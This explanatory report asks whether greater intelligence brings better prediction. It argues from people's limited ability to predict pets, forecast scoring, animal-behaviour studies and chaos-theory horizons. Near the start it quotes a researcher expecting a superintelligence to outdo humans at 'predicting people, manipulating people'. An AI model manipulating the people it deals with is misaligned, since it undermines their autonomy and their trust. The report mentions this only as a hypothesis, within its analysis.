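# Does greater intelligence bring better prediction? Pets, people and superintelligence

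## What does the comparison with dogs and cats claim?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether such a system could foresee what people will do. Nobody has one to test, so the argument often starts from the existing gap in intelligence between people and other animals. A cat's owner, for example, is almost sure that the cat will come at the sound of a tin opening, but has little idea where it will sit at three o'clock next Tuesday and could at best name its favourite chair.

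Those two facts about one cat support two opposite arguments about superintelligence.

### One gap, two arguments

The hopeful argument generalises from the tin. ("Hopeful" refers to what prediction can achieve; somebody who accepts the argument may well find the prospect alarming.) It has four steps:

1. People forecast better than dogs and cats do, and what they forecast includes the behaviour of dogs and cats.
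2. They forecast better because they are more intelligent.
3. A superintelligence would exceed people in intelligence by at least as much as people exceed their pets.
4. So it would out-predict people by a similar margin, and human behaviour would be among the things it foresaw.

In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, Shulsky quotes an AI researcher who makes a similar comparison with chimpanzees. The researcher expects a superintelligence to outwit humans and be better than them at "predicting people, manipulating people, and social skills", just as humans are better than chimpanzees at practically everything.

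The sceptical argument generalises from next Tuesday:

1. People are vastly more intelligent than dogs and cats.
2. People still cannot foresee the detailed behaviour of a dog or a cat.
3. So a vast gap in intelligence does not guarantee detailed foresight.
4. A superintelligence would stand to people roughly as people stand to their pets.
5. So it may be unable to foresee human behaviour in detail.

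A similar argument, easily confused with this one, also involves a cat. In the talk *Superintelligence*, Cegłowski (2016) imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking knows a lot about cats and can model his cat's behaviour, yet he cannot persuade it to get in. The example is about persuasion rather than prediction, since Hawking may predict perfectly well that the cat will refuse. Cegłowski also suggested that a sufficiently superior mind might be no more able to think like a human than people are able to think like a cat. This matters for prediction because people predict one another partly by imagining themselves in the other's place. If a very large gap in intelligence removes that method, a superior mind's better reasoning may be partly offset by its being less familiar with how people think.

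Both arguments have weaknesses. The hopeful one depends on intelligence being the cause of the owner's success, but the owner has other advantages. The owner buys the food, decides when to serve it and keeps the doors shut, so predicting that the cat will eat at six is partly predicting the owner's own behaviour. People also inherit what earlier people learned about cats. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that the chimpanzee comparison rests on a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, but do not dominate them. The post's author suspects a qualitative difference between humans and all other animals, and sees no strong reason to expect a second such divide above us. The post is about power, and its author calls it "underinformed musings", but the objection also applies to prediction, because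 one gap is not enough to establish a trend.

The sceptical argument is valid as far as its third step, since a single counterexample is enough to defeat a guarantee. It shows much less about what a determined forecaster could do. Hardly any owner has tried to predict where a cat will sit a week ahead using cameras, a log of where it sat before and a statistical model, so owners' failure to predict this may reflect a lack of interest. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* makes the general point that prediction may have limits that humans are nowhere near reaching.

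The two arguments also share a flaw. When we move from an owner predicting a cat to a superintelligence predicting the owner, the forecaster becomes more capable, but the subject also changes from a cat to a person. A person's week might be easier to predict than a cat's, because people keep calendars and hold jobs, or it might be harder, because people read forecasts about themselves and react. We can't work out which is true from the size of the gap in intelligence.

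### Patterns and particulars

The arguments also concern different forecasts. An owner who expects the cat to come when a tin is opened is relying on a pattern seen hundreds of times, and is predicting only the next half minute. A forecast of where the cat will sit next Tuesday concerns one specific event, days away. Forecasts about a cat can be general or specific, and near or distant, in any combination.

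| | Within a minute | Weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Broad pattern | The cat will come to an open tin | The cat will still sleep for much of the day |
| Particular | A sleeping cat will still be on the same cushion | Which cushion the cat will choose at three o'clock on a given Tuesday |

The owner fails to predict the cat only in the bottom right cell. Someone who argues from the other three cells and someone who argues from that one can both be right about the cat, and the same may be true of a superintelligence's forecasts of people.

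The division also appears outside the home. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* applies it to chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Forecasters may be unable to predict what a chaotic system will do in particular, but the statistics of its motion remain predictable. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that a person who plays Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. So the less able party can still predict something about the more able one, provided the question is about the result and not the steps that lead to it. Whether people can predict a cat, a chess program or another person therefore depends on what they are trying to predict about it.

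In 2023 Ross Douthat asked sceptically in *Fear of an A.I. Pundit*, a column for *The New York Times*, whether a much greater machine intelligence would find it significantly easier to predict the future. He used his own record as evidence. He thinks he predicts large trends reasonably well, such as the Republican Party's turn into a working-class coalition, but does no better than guesswork on the specific events that come out of them. For example, he understood the forces behind Donald Trump but repeatedly predicted that Trump would not be the nominee in 2016.

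Douthat grants that some people predict better than others. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on superforecasters, the people with the best records in large forecasting tournaments. He writes that they beat the pundits, but not by enough for a statesman to rely on them for a run of geopolitical victories. A far superior intelligence, in his view, would have to foresee something as specific as a plot against a dictator, including the month and the conspirators. He guesses that no intelligence will manage this, because there are "diminishing returns to any kind of intelligence as a tool of prophecy".

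As he says, this is an assumption. His evidence comes from within the human range, from a columnist up to a superforecaster, and even if improvement in prediction levels off there, it need not stay level beyond that range. His column is useful mainly because he states the dispute precisely. He grants that more ability brings some improvement, asks how much, and focuses his doubt on predictions of specific events.

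### What "more intelligent" can mean

Testing either argument requires a definition of "more intelligent" that can be checked without looking at forecasts. In a widely cited definition, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This report defines it similarly, as the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task, judged on tasks other than forecasting. Under this definition, one mind could be much more intelligent than another but no better at predicting where the cat will sit, so evidence is needed to determine whether this ever happens.

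*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, defines a more intelligent agent as one that is better at predicting the future, anticipating the effects of its own actions, and choosing among those actions. Under this definition, greater intelligence necessarily includes better prediction, so there is no need to observe cats or score forecasts to establish the link.

The paper then argues that exponential growth in knowledge may yield only modest, linear growth in the ability to predict, and it concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally more intelligent than people. This is a claim about forecasting, which the paper extends to minds through its definition of intelligence. Under that definition, a machine that proved every open theorem and designed better engines, but could forecast the next year no better than people can, would count as barely more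 intelligent.

The underlying claim does not depend on the definition, because the paper actually varies computing power and the accuracy of measurement, and one can ask how these affect prediction. The AI Impacts essay takes this approach more openly. Its section *The Power of Intelligence* describes a superintelligence by its resources: arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or an arbitrarily large amount of computation, memory or bandwidth, within the laws of physics. Any limit on such a system would also apply to every weaker system, but whether a limit exists remains an open question.

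The word "margin" in the hopeful argument raises another difficulty, because there is currently no single scale of intelligence on which to compare the step from cat to person with the step from person to superintelligence. One view, in a discussion on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, is that intelligence exists only relative to goals and environments, so there are as many intelligences as there are pairs of the two. If that is right, no such scale is possible. Forecasts, however, can be measured on a single scale.

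### How to score a forecast

A forecast is a probability, or a number with a stated range, that somebody gives for an outcome before knowing it. Researchers commonly grade probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if the event happens and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it does not. One who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

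What score should a forecaster expect? Let p be the best probability that anyone could obtain with the information available at the time, and f the probability that the forecaster states. The event happens with probability p and costs (1 − f)²; it fails to happen with probability 1 − p and costs f². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The last step adds and subtracts p². Suppose p is 0.7. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and expects a score of 0.21. Forecasters who say 0.5 or 0.9 both expect 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, because the formula adds the same amount for equal errors in either direction. A forecaster who declares the event certain expects 0.30, which is worse than the score for saying 0.5.

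The term (f − p)² measures the error from reducible uncertainty (sometimes called epistemic), which more knowledge, more data or better reasoning would remove. The term p(1 − p) measures irreducible uncertainty (sometimes called aleatoric), which remains even for a forecaster who makes perfect use of all the information obtainable at the time. Greater ability can shrink the first term to zero, but it can reduce the second only if it makes new information obtainable.

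How much of a forecaster's error is reducible depends on what information is obtainable. Suppose a cat spends 90% of sunny afternoons on the windowsill and 10% of cloudy ones, and that half of all afternoons are sunny. An owner who ignores the weather can only give the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases. Here it is 50%, and the owner scores 0.25. A second owner looks at the sky at noon, says 90% or 10% accordingly, and scores 0.09, so 0.16 of the first owner's score was reducible. If the question is asked several months in advance, the cat's habits are the same, but nobody can know whether that afternoon will be sunny. The best obtainable probability for both owners is then 50%, and the best score either can expect is 0.25. The time at which a forecast becomes no better than the base rate is its prediction horizon, which for this question depends more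 on the weather than on the owner's intelligence.

Both owners are well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. The owner who says 50% every day meets this standard because the event happens on half the days, but the forecast gives the household no information about any particular afternoon. Calibration is worth having, but a forecaster can achieve it by repeating the base rate.

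A score depends on the questions as well as on the forecaster, so scores are comparable only on shared questions. If the cat comes to 98% of opened tins, a perfect forecast about the tin will score about 0.02 on average, while a perfect forecast about an event with a 70% chance will average 0.21. A commenter on *AI Forecasting Bots Incoming*, another LessWrong post, makes the same point about prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price can be read as a probability. The commenter notes that a site will worsen its average score by adding a daily market on a coin flip and improve it by adding one on a single face of a twenty-sided die. The formula gives 0.25 for the coin and 0.0475 for the die, though neither forecast takes any insight.

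A single outcome also proves little, because it takes a long series of questions to separate skill from luck. Douthat borrows an example from Tetlock: early in the Syrian civil war, a typical pundit might have given President Bashar al-Assad a 40% chance of losing power within six months, while superforecasters put it below 25%. Assad stayed in power, so the pundit scores 0.16 and the superforecasters less than 0.0625. The superforecasters would have scored better even if 40% had been the true probability, because any lower forecast scores better when the event does not happen.

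A long series does not reveal p either. A score is the sum of the two terms, and the same total can come from excellent forecasts of hard questions or mediocre forecasts of easier ones. Much of the disagreement about superhuman forecasting is about how much each term contributes. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. They believe that the "irreducible error" is high and that humans are already close to it. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves (2026) reaches a similar view of most things people want to predict, but he says in a footnote that he means the next couple of years and that "maybe all bets are off for an actual superintelligence". Neither prediction is quite the same as the sceptical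 argument about pets.

### Three things "better" can mean

The formula lets us separate three claims that the comparison with pets combines. Suppose again that an event has a best obtainable probability of 0.7. Assume, for illustration, that each step up in intelligence halves the distance between the forecast and that probability. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 then moves to 0.6, 0.65 and 0.675. The expected scores are 0.25, 0.22, 0.2125 and about 0.2106.

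Each equal step in intelligence makes the forecaster more accurate, but the gains shrink from 0.03 to 0.0075 to about 0.0019, each a quarter of the one before. The total improvement is also limited, because no number of steps will take the score below 0.21.

The fourth step of the hopeful argument is a claim of proportional improvement ("by a similar margin"). The evidence cited for it, that people predict better than their pets, supports at most the claim that the more intelligent party predicts better. The size of the margin can't be measured from this evidence, because cats don't state probabilities and so have no Brier score. A similar margin also may not be possible on questions where people have already made most of the available improvement. In the example, a person who says 0.6 has lowered the expected Brier score by 0.03 out of a possible 0.04, so even a far more intelligent forecaster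 could lower it by only 0.01 more.

Forecasters could improve without limit only if the floor fell towards zero on question after question. A forecaster can lower it on some questions by finding information that nobody had before, as the second owner did by looking at the sky, but how far it can fall depends on the question. Alexander (2026), in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, contrasts two extremes. Sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so their games stay close to coin flips. At the other extreme, he suggests that somebody who truly understood both AI and economics might be able to remove almost all the uncertainty about whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. He also thinks it should be uncontroversial that the highest attainable accuracy is above today's best, if only because the best human forecaster sometimes has a bad day, and below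 perfection, because one can always ask about quantum events that are unpredictable in principle.

If he is right, there is little doubt that some improvement is possible and little prospect of unlimited improvement, so the dispute is over the size of the gap between the best human score and the floor. The question would still matter if the gap were small. *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, though sceptical, observes that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds ahead of another can dominate trading.

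## How well do people predict dogs and cats?

The hopeful argument's premises are that people predict the behaviour of dogs and cats well, and that they do so because they are more intelligent. Researchers have tested parts of the first premise, usually by playing people a few seconds of video or sound. The second is harder to test, because an owner who predicts a cat correctly may be using general intelligence, familiarity with cats or with that one cat, or tools such as a camera, a log or a statistical model. If an owner predicts better than an equally intelligent stranger, the likely reason is familiarity. A simple program that predicts better than both probably does so because of its data.

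### Guessing how an encounter will end

Donnier, Kovács and colleagues (2020), in *Experience has a limited effect on humans’ ability to predict the outcome*, asked 77 people to predict what would happen between two dogs, two children or two macaque monkeys. Each clip lasted two to five seconds and stopped just before the pair interacted. Participants then said whether the outcome would be aggressive, playful or neutral, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. They saw equal numbers of each outcome. Averaging over the three outcomes gives these rates of correct answers:

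| Clips showing | People with experience of the species | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs | 54% | 55% |
| Two children | 66% | 66% |
| Two macaques | 82% | 67% |

People therefore predict dogs better than chance, at least a few seconds ahead. But the "experienced" group, who had spent more than a year in daily or almost daily contact with dogs, did no better than the rest. Both groups predicted play much better than aggression, the outcome an owner in a park most needs to foresee. The experienced group got 43% of the aggressive encounters right and the others 41%. When participants missed an aggressive outcome, they expected play about as often as they expected nothing to happen.

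People with more experience were more confident about dogs (a correlation of 0.41), but the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The macaque clips were the exception. The 14 experienced participants, who worked with primates, clearly did better than the people whose experience was with dogs or children. Watching animals professionally may teach something that living with them does not, though the group was small.

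Epperlein, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Context and prediction matter for the interpretation of social interactions across species*, ran a similar test with 92 people. Half of them predicted what would happen next in each clip by choosing among three written descriptions. They beat chance in nearly every category, but did significantly worse than chance on aggressive dog encounters. The two papers share four of their five authors, and their clips match the same description, so together they are little more than one piece of evidence.

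Neither paper found that people were better overall at predicting members of their own species. The clips of one species may have been harder than those of another, so this doesn't show that children are as hard to predict as monkeys. Some answers marked wrong may also have been right, since outside experts who classified the clips independently agreed with the researchers on 83% of them.

### Reading faces and situations

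More studies have asked whether people can tell how an animal feels. An animal's mood is a clue to what it will do next, though judging it is not quite forecasting. For *Humans can identify cats’ affective states from subtle facial expressions*, Dawson, Cheal and colleagues (2019) had 6,329 people each watch 20 clips of cats' faces and judge whether the cat was in a positive or a negative state. The researchers classified the states mainly by what the cats did, such as approaching something or retreating from it. They hid the surroundings, removed the sound and left out obvious signals such as flattened ears from the clips.

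The average score was 11.85 out of 20, or 59%, where guessing would give 10. About 13% of participants scored 15 or more, which only about 2% would manage by luck, so some people have real skill. Participants who had ever owned a cat, had lived with cats for longer or had more of them did no better. Vets did slightly better, with 11% higher odds of a correct answer, which would raise a score of 59% to between 61% and 62%.

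The choice of clips mattered more than that. The researchers split 40 clips into two sets, and different members of the team found most of the clips in each. The odds of a correct answer were 26% lower on the second set. Scores for single clips ranged from 17% to 89%. There is therefore no single figure for how well people read cats, even with one method and one team.

People seem to rely heavily on what is happening around a dog when they judge its emotions. ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) describes two experiments by Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne of Arizona State University. They filmed a dog in pleasant situations, such as seeing its leash or a treat, and in unpleasant ones, such as being mildly told off or seeing a vacuum cleaner. In the first experiment, viewers who saw the whole scene could tell the good situations from the bad, but the average ratings from those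 who saw only the dog did not separate the two, according to Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals*.

In the second experiment, the researchers edited the films so that the dog's reaction to one thing looked like a reaction to another. Viewers called the dog agitated when it seemed to be reacting to the vacuum cleaner, and happy when the same movements seemed to be a reaction to the leash. Most believed they were judging the dog's behaviour. Faunalytics also reports that people with more experience of dogs were less likely to identify negative states.

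The researchers regard this as a failure, and it can be one for a dog's welfare, but the habit is more useful for forecasting. Outside a laboratory nobody edits the scene, and a leash usually does mean a walk. A viewer who looks at the leash and ignores the dog is in effect using the base rate for dogs that have just seen a leash. That works for most dogs on most days, but it fails for a dog that is in pain for no visible reason, because nothing in the surroundings shows that it is an exception. This is one way people could predict dogs well in general but poorly in particular cases.

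### Owners, strangers and software

The clearest evidence that familiarity helps comes from a study of meows by Ellis and colleagues, described in *What's in a Meow?* (Prato-Previde, Cannas and colleagues, 2020). People tried to work out what situation had produced a meow, and they beat chance only when the cat was their own. The listener's intelligence is the same whichever cat is meowing, so the difference must come from knowing the individual animal.

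The evidence is mixed on whether general experience with cats helps. In their own study, Prato-Previde and colleagues played 225 adults six meows from cats that were waiting for food, alone in an unfamiliar room or being brushed. Fewer than half of the listeners matched the meows to the right situation. Listeners recognised the food meows best, and cat owners did better than other people on the other two situations. The test was harder than everyday life in one respect, because the researchers deliberately chose one typical and one untypical meow for each situation.

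Domestication and life with humans may explain why people do best with the food meow. Cats seldom meow at one another, and undomesticated cats rarely meow at people once they are adult. Some researchers think domestication and life with humans produced the meow. If so, a meowing cat is helping its owner correctly predict that it is about to demand dinner.

Instruments can pick up more than the ear does. For *Automatic Classification of Cat Vocalizations Emitted in Different Contexts* (2019), Ntalampiras, Ludovico and colleagues recorded 448 meows from 21 cats in the same three situations, using a small microphone on each cat's collar. Their program measures how a meow's energy is spread across frequencies and how that pattern changes over time. It then compares the situations two at a time. For example, it might first decide between food and brushing, discard the less likely one, and compare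 the other with isolation. The researchers call the results excellent.

The program had an unfair advantage over the human listeners because it learned from labelled examples in the same collection, while they heard six recordings and had no training. Its success still suggests that the meows contain information that most people miss. The program has little or no general intelligence, so its success comes from its microphone and training.

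Something similar happens with cats in pain. Dawson and colleagues describe work by Holden and colleagues, who showed vets and veterinary nurses photographs of cats' faces. The professionals often failed to tell which cats were in pain. But Holden's team measured the photographs and found that pain produced small, consistent changes in muzzle shape and ear position, and they used the measurements to develop training tools. The professionals' uncertainty was therefore at least partly reducible.

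### Predicting a dog in a new home

Most of these studies concern the present moment or the next few seconds, but animal shelters try to predict much further ahead. Staff provoke a dog in a short test and use its reaction to judge whether it will be dangerous to people after it is adopted. *No better than flipping a coin* (Patronek and Bradley, 2016) argued that these tests do not predict well enough to be useful. *When you do the math, behavior evaluations flunk*, a summary from the National Canine Research Council, with which Patronek and Bradley are both affiliated, says that when a dog fails the test, the result is much more likely to be wrong than right.

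Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 10 in every 100 dogs would behave dangerously in a home, and the test correctly classifies 70% of dangerous dogs and 70% of safe ones. It flags 7 of the 10 dangerous dogs, but also 27 of the 90 safe ones. Only 7 of the 34 flagged dogs, about 21%, are dangerous.

The test in this example is informative, because a flagged dog is about twice as likely to be dangerous as the average dog, but its usefulness depends on how staff use the result. If they ignore it and give every dog the base rate of 10%, their expected Brier score is 0.09. If they give flagged dogs 21% and the others 4.5%, the score improves slightly, to 0.084. If they treat every flagged dog as certainly dangerous and every other dog as certainly safe, they are wrong about 30 dogs in 100 and score 0.30, far worse than if they had ignored the test.

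A 2019 follow-up review of existing research reached a similar conclusion. The National Canine Research Council says the review evaluated every study that had made claims about the tests' reliability, validity or predictive ability. According to AVMA's *Study* (2019), a news item from the American Veterinary Medical Association, the reviewers found no shelter test that met accepted scientific criteria for routine use. They called for a moratorium on deciding a dog's fate by a test alone, which is narrower than telling shelters to stop assessing dogs. Maddie's Fund (2016), an animal welfare foundation, asked whether the first paper had really suggested that shelters stop assessing dogs and answered "Not exactly". Patronek and Bradley worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

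A dog's behaviour is hard to predict partly because it changes over time, and because a reaction provoked in a shelter may not recur in a house. More intelligence would help an assessor only up to a point, since the assessor still sees the dog only in the shelter.

### What pets anticipate about people

The hopeful argument also depends on people predicting their pets better than the pets predict them. Research on the animals' side mostly tests whether they notice human moods. *Emotion Recognition in Cats* (Quaranta, d'Ingeo and colleagues, 2020) found that cats combine sight and sound to recognise human emotions, and seem to adjust their behaviour accordingly. In an experiment reviewed in *Relationship between asymmetric nostril use and human emotional odours in cats*, cats spent longer in contact with owners who looked happy than with owners who looked angry, but the experimenters concluded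 that human emotional cues affect cats only modestly. Dogs are more likely than cats to change their behaviour in response to a person's reaction, according to the review *Feline Cognition and the Role of Nutrition*.

Noticing that somebody is angry is different from anticipating what they will do next. A dog that runs to the door when its owner picks up the leash is anticipating a walk, which it probably learned to do from hundreds of earlier walks. An owner who expects the cat to come when a tin is opened has learned in much the same way. A pet may be about as accurate as a person at predictions like these, because extra intelligence can improve them very little.

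A pet can also predict better than its owner when it has better information. A dog may smell or hear a visitor on the path, and so expect the doorbell before the people indoors know that anybody is coming. Nobody knows to what extent this is true of cats. *Unanswered Questions and Hypotheses about Domestic Cat Behavior* recommends that new tests of cats' perception include smell as well as vision, since smell probably helps cats to recognise individual people. Attention may matter too, because a dog with little else to do can spend an evening watching its owner while the owner watches television.

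A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, citing Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, says that chimpanzees are better than people at finding the equilibrium in games that require random play. In such games, a player who falls into a pattern loses to an opponent who notices it. This is a second-hand summary and does not concern pets, but if it is right, the more intelligent species is not always better at games that depend on anticipating an opponent.

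### One cat, six questions

Suppose a cat eats on 98% of evenings. At three in the afternoon, it is in the house on 95% of days and in the bedroom on 40%. It is now three o'clock, and the owner can see where the cat is. The table gives expected Brier scores for this invented example, and the last column shows how much the owner gains by looking at the cat instead of stating the base rate.

| Question | Base rate | Score from the base rate | Score after looking | Gain |
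|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it eat tonight? | 98% | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Will it be in the bedroom in one minute? | 40% | 0.240 | 0.023 | 0.217 |
| Will it be in the bedroom in an hour? | 40% | 0.240 | 0.180 | 0.060 |
| Will it be in the bedroom at this time tomorrow? | 40% | 0.240 | 0.238 | 0.002 |
| Will it be in the bedroom at this time in thirty days? | 40% | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Will it be anywhere in the house at this time in thirty days? | 95% | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 |

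In the third row, the owner gives a 70% chance that the cat will be in the bedroom in an hour if it is there now, and a 20% chance if it is elsewhere. If both probabilities are right, the expected score is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.18. The two probabilities are 97% and 2% for one minute ahead, and 46% and 36% for tomorrow. By thirty days both are 40%, so the question has passed its prediction horizon. In the first row, the owner notices that the cat looks unwell on 4% of evenings. The cat eats on half of those evenings and on all the others.

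The last row has one of the best scores in the table, but the owner does no better there than the base rate. Much of what people would call predicting a cat well is probably just knowing the base rate. The owner gains most by looking at the cat to answer a question about a particular room one minute ahead.

Knowing the base rate also helps, and for longer than a recent sighting does. A visitor who knows only that the home has four rooms might give the bedroom 25%. The visitor's expected score is then 0.240 + (0.40 − 0.25)², or about 0.263, whether the question is about tomorrow or next month. The owner's familiarity with the cat therefore still improves the expected score by about 0.02 at thirty days, long after seeing the cat in the bedroom has stopped helping.

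A log of where the cat has been could extend the horizon further. Suppose the owner learns from it that the cat is in the bedroom on 80% of Tuesdays, because somebody vacuums downstairs, and on a third of other days. The overall rate is still 40%, but for a Tuesday several weeks ahead, a forecaster who says 80% expects a score of 0.16, while one who says 40% expects 0.32. The zero in the fifth row applies to an owner who has only looked at the cat, and somebody with better records might do better.

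### How much weight the pet evidence can bear

None of these studies compared more intelligent forecasters with less intelligent ones, or gave a person and a pet the same prediction task. The closest evidence comes from Dawson and colleagues, who found that participants' education did not help to predict how well they read cats' faces. This is weak evidence, because education is a crude measure of intelligence and nearly four fifths of the participants had a degree. Still, the studies provide no support for the second step of the hopeful argument, that people forecast better because they are more intelligent. When some people did predict better than others, they were usually people who knew the individual animal or had watched many animals professionally.

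People's poor scores support the sceptical argument less than they might seem to. The participants were volunteers given a few seconds of video or sound, and the experimenters had often removed the cues that an owner would normally use. The participants did not practise on examples with known answers, which is the training that Dawson and colleagues suggest trying next. They chose between categories instead of stating probabilities, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores. None of the researchers tried to forecast a cat's movements with cameras and a log, and hardly any owners have tried it either. Owners have little reason to, since they can usually find the cat by looking for it.

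## How does chaos limit any forecaster, however able?

Nobody knows how far ahead an owner with a camera and a log could forecast a cat's movements, but physicists can calculate the limit for some simpler systems.

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything at one instant. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. AI Impacts gives this picture as one reason people expect a superintelligence to excel at almost everything. But Laplace's intelligence knew the present exactly. *Predictability*, by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, credits Henri Poincaré with recognizing that a forecaster whose knowledge is slightly inexact can see far ahead only if the system does not magnify the error too quickly. Chaotic systems magnify small errors so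 quickly that such a forecaster cannot see far ahead.

### How a small error grows

As an example of chaos, Boffetta and colleagues use a rule that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by 4, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. A forecaster might measure the starting number as 0.1234 when it is really 0.1235.

| Step | Forecast | Truth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1234 | 0.1235 | 0.0001 |
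| 1 | 0.4936 | 0.4940 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.9744 | 0.9760 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.8976 | 0.9040 | 0.0064 |
| 4 | 0.5904 | 0.6160 | 0.0256 |
| 5 | 0.3616 | 0.4640 | 0.1024 |
| 6 | 0.4464 | 0.8560 | 0.4096 |

The forecaster knows the rule and makes no arithmetic mistakes, and nothing random happens. The forecast is still badly wrong after six steps because each step multiplies the error by 4.

In any chaotic system, a small error δ grows on average to about δe^(λt) after a time t. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences grow, and a system is chaotic if λ is positive. Let Δ be the error that makes the forecast useless. The forecast fails at the time T when the error reaches that size:

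δe^(λT) = Δ, and therefore T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

In the example, λ is ln 4, or about 1.39 per step. If an error of 0.25 is too much, T is ln(2,500)/1.39, or about 5.6 steps, which matches the table.

The horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same amount, ln(10)/λ, or about 1.7 steps here, however good the instrument already is. Doubling the horizon from 5.6 steps to 11.3 would require measuring 2,500 times more precisely. The exponent matters much more than the starting error, and it is a property of the system, so better reasoning cannot lower it.

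A slightly wrong theory has much the same effect as a slightly wrong measurement. Boffetta and colleagues show this with the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system, by giving the forecaster a perfect starting state but a small error in one of the constants. After a brief initial period, the forecast drifts from the truth at the usual exponential rate. Refining a theory that is already nearly right therefore also brings only logarithmic gains. Discovering the theory in the first place brings a larger gain, since somebody who had never worked out the multiply-by-4 rule could not forecast even the first step.

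The formula also assumes that large errors grow at the same rate as small ones. Larger errors usually grow more slowly, so the horizon is usually longer than the formula gives. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* replaces the single exponent with a growth rate that depends on the size of the error, and adds up the time the error takes to pass through each size.

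This correction does not always favour the forecaster with better instruments. In turbulent fluids, according to *Predictability in the large*, an error ten times smaller grows a hundred times faster. If that held for errors of every size, the horizon would be proportional to Δ² − δ², where δ is the starting error and Δ is the largest tolerable error. A forecaster whose starting error was a tenth of the tolerable one would already have 99% of the longest possible horizon. In a real fluid the pattern holds only over a range of sizes, and the evidence for it comes from theory and from simulations of a simplified model. Within that range, the horizon grows even more slowly than logarithmically as measurement improves.

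### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, calculated the horizon for a simplified game of pinball. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm form a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The board is flat and has no friction, and the ball bounces off the disks without losing speed. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

To see how errors grow, imagine two balls travelling side by side on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart.

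1. They hit a disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, its surface faces in slightly different directions at those points, and the angle between the directions is at least d/R.
2. A bounce doubles that difference, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R.
3. They travel at least a distance L before reaching the next disk, by which time they are at least 2Ld/R apart.

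With Heninger's measurements, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk that the other missed.

The formula gives the horizon for other starting errors, taking 2 cm as the error that makes the forecast useless.

| Error in the starting position | Roughly the size of | Horizon in bounces |
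|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | The thickness of paper | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | A bacterium | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | A small molecule | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres | An atom | 11.9 |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision lets a forecaster predict about 1.4 more bounces. A millionfold improvement, from the thickness of paper to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine. Heninger allows that a superintelligence might predict better than people after 8 bounces if it designed sharper cameras or more precise parts, but he argues that it would soon meet the same limit.

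He argues that precision is limited in principle to the width of an atom, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more exact position means a less exact velocity. This limit seems too coarse for an object as heavy as a pinball. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) calculated that, even with the best compromise between the two uncertainties, quantum effects blur the point of a billiard ball's next collision by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, around two million times less than the width of an atom. If a pinball is similar, and uncertainty grows fivefold with each bounce as Heninger estimates, the quantum limit is about 21 bounces instead of 12.

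His conclusion still holds after the correction, because a floor two million times lower adds only nine bounces. Twelve bounces may also be closer to the practical limit, since the ball and disks are made of atoms and are not smooth at smaller scales. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that quantum uncertainty dominates after about 8 collisions on a real billiard table, where the balls travel much further between collisions relative to their size. For bumper cars, they estimate 25 collisions.

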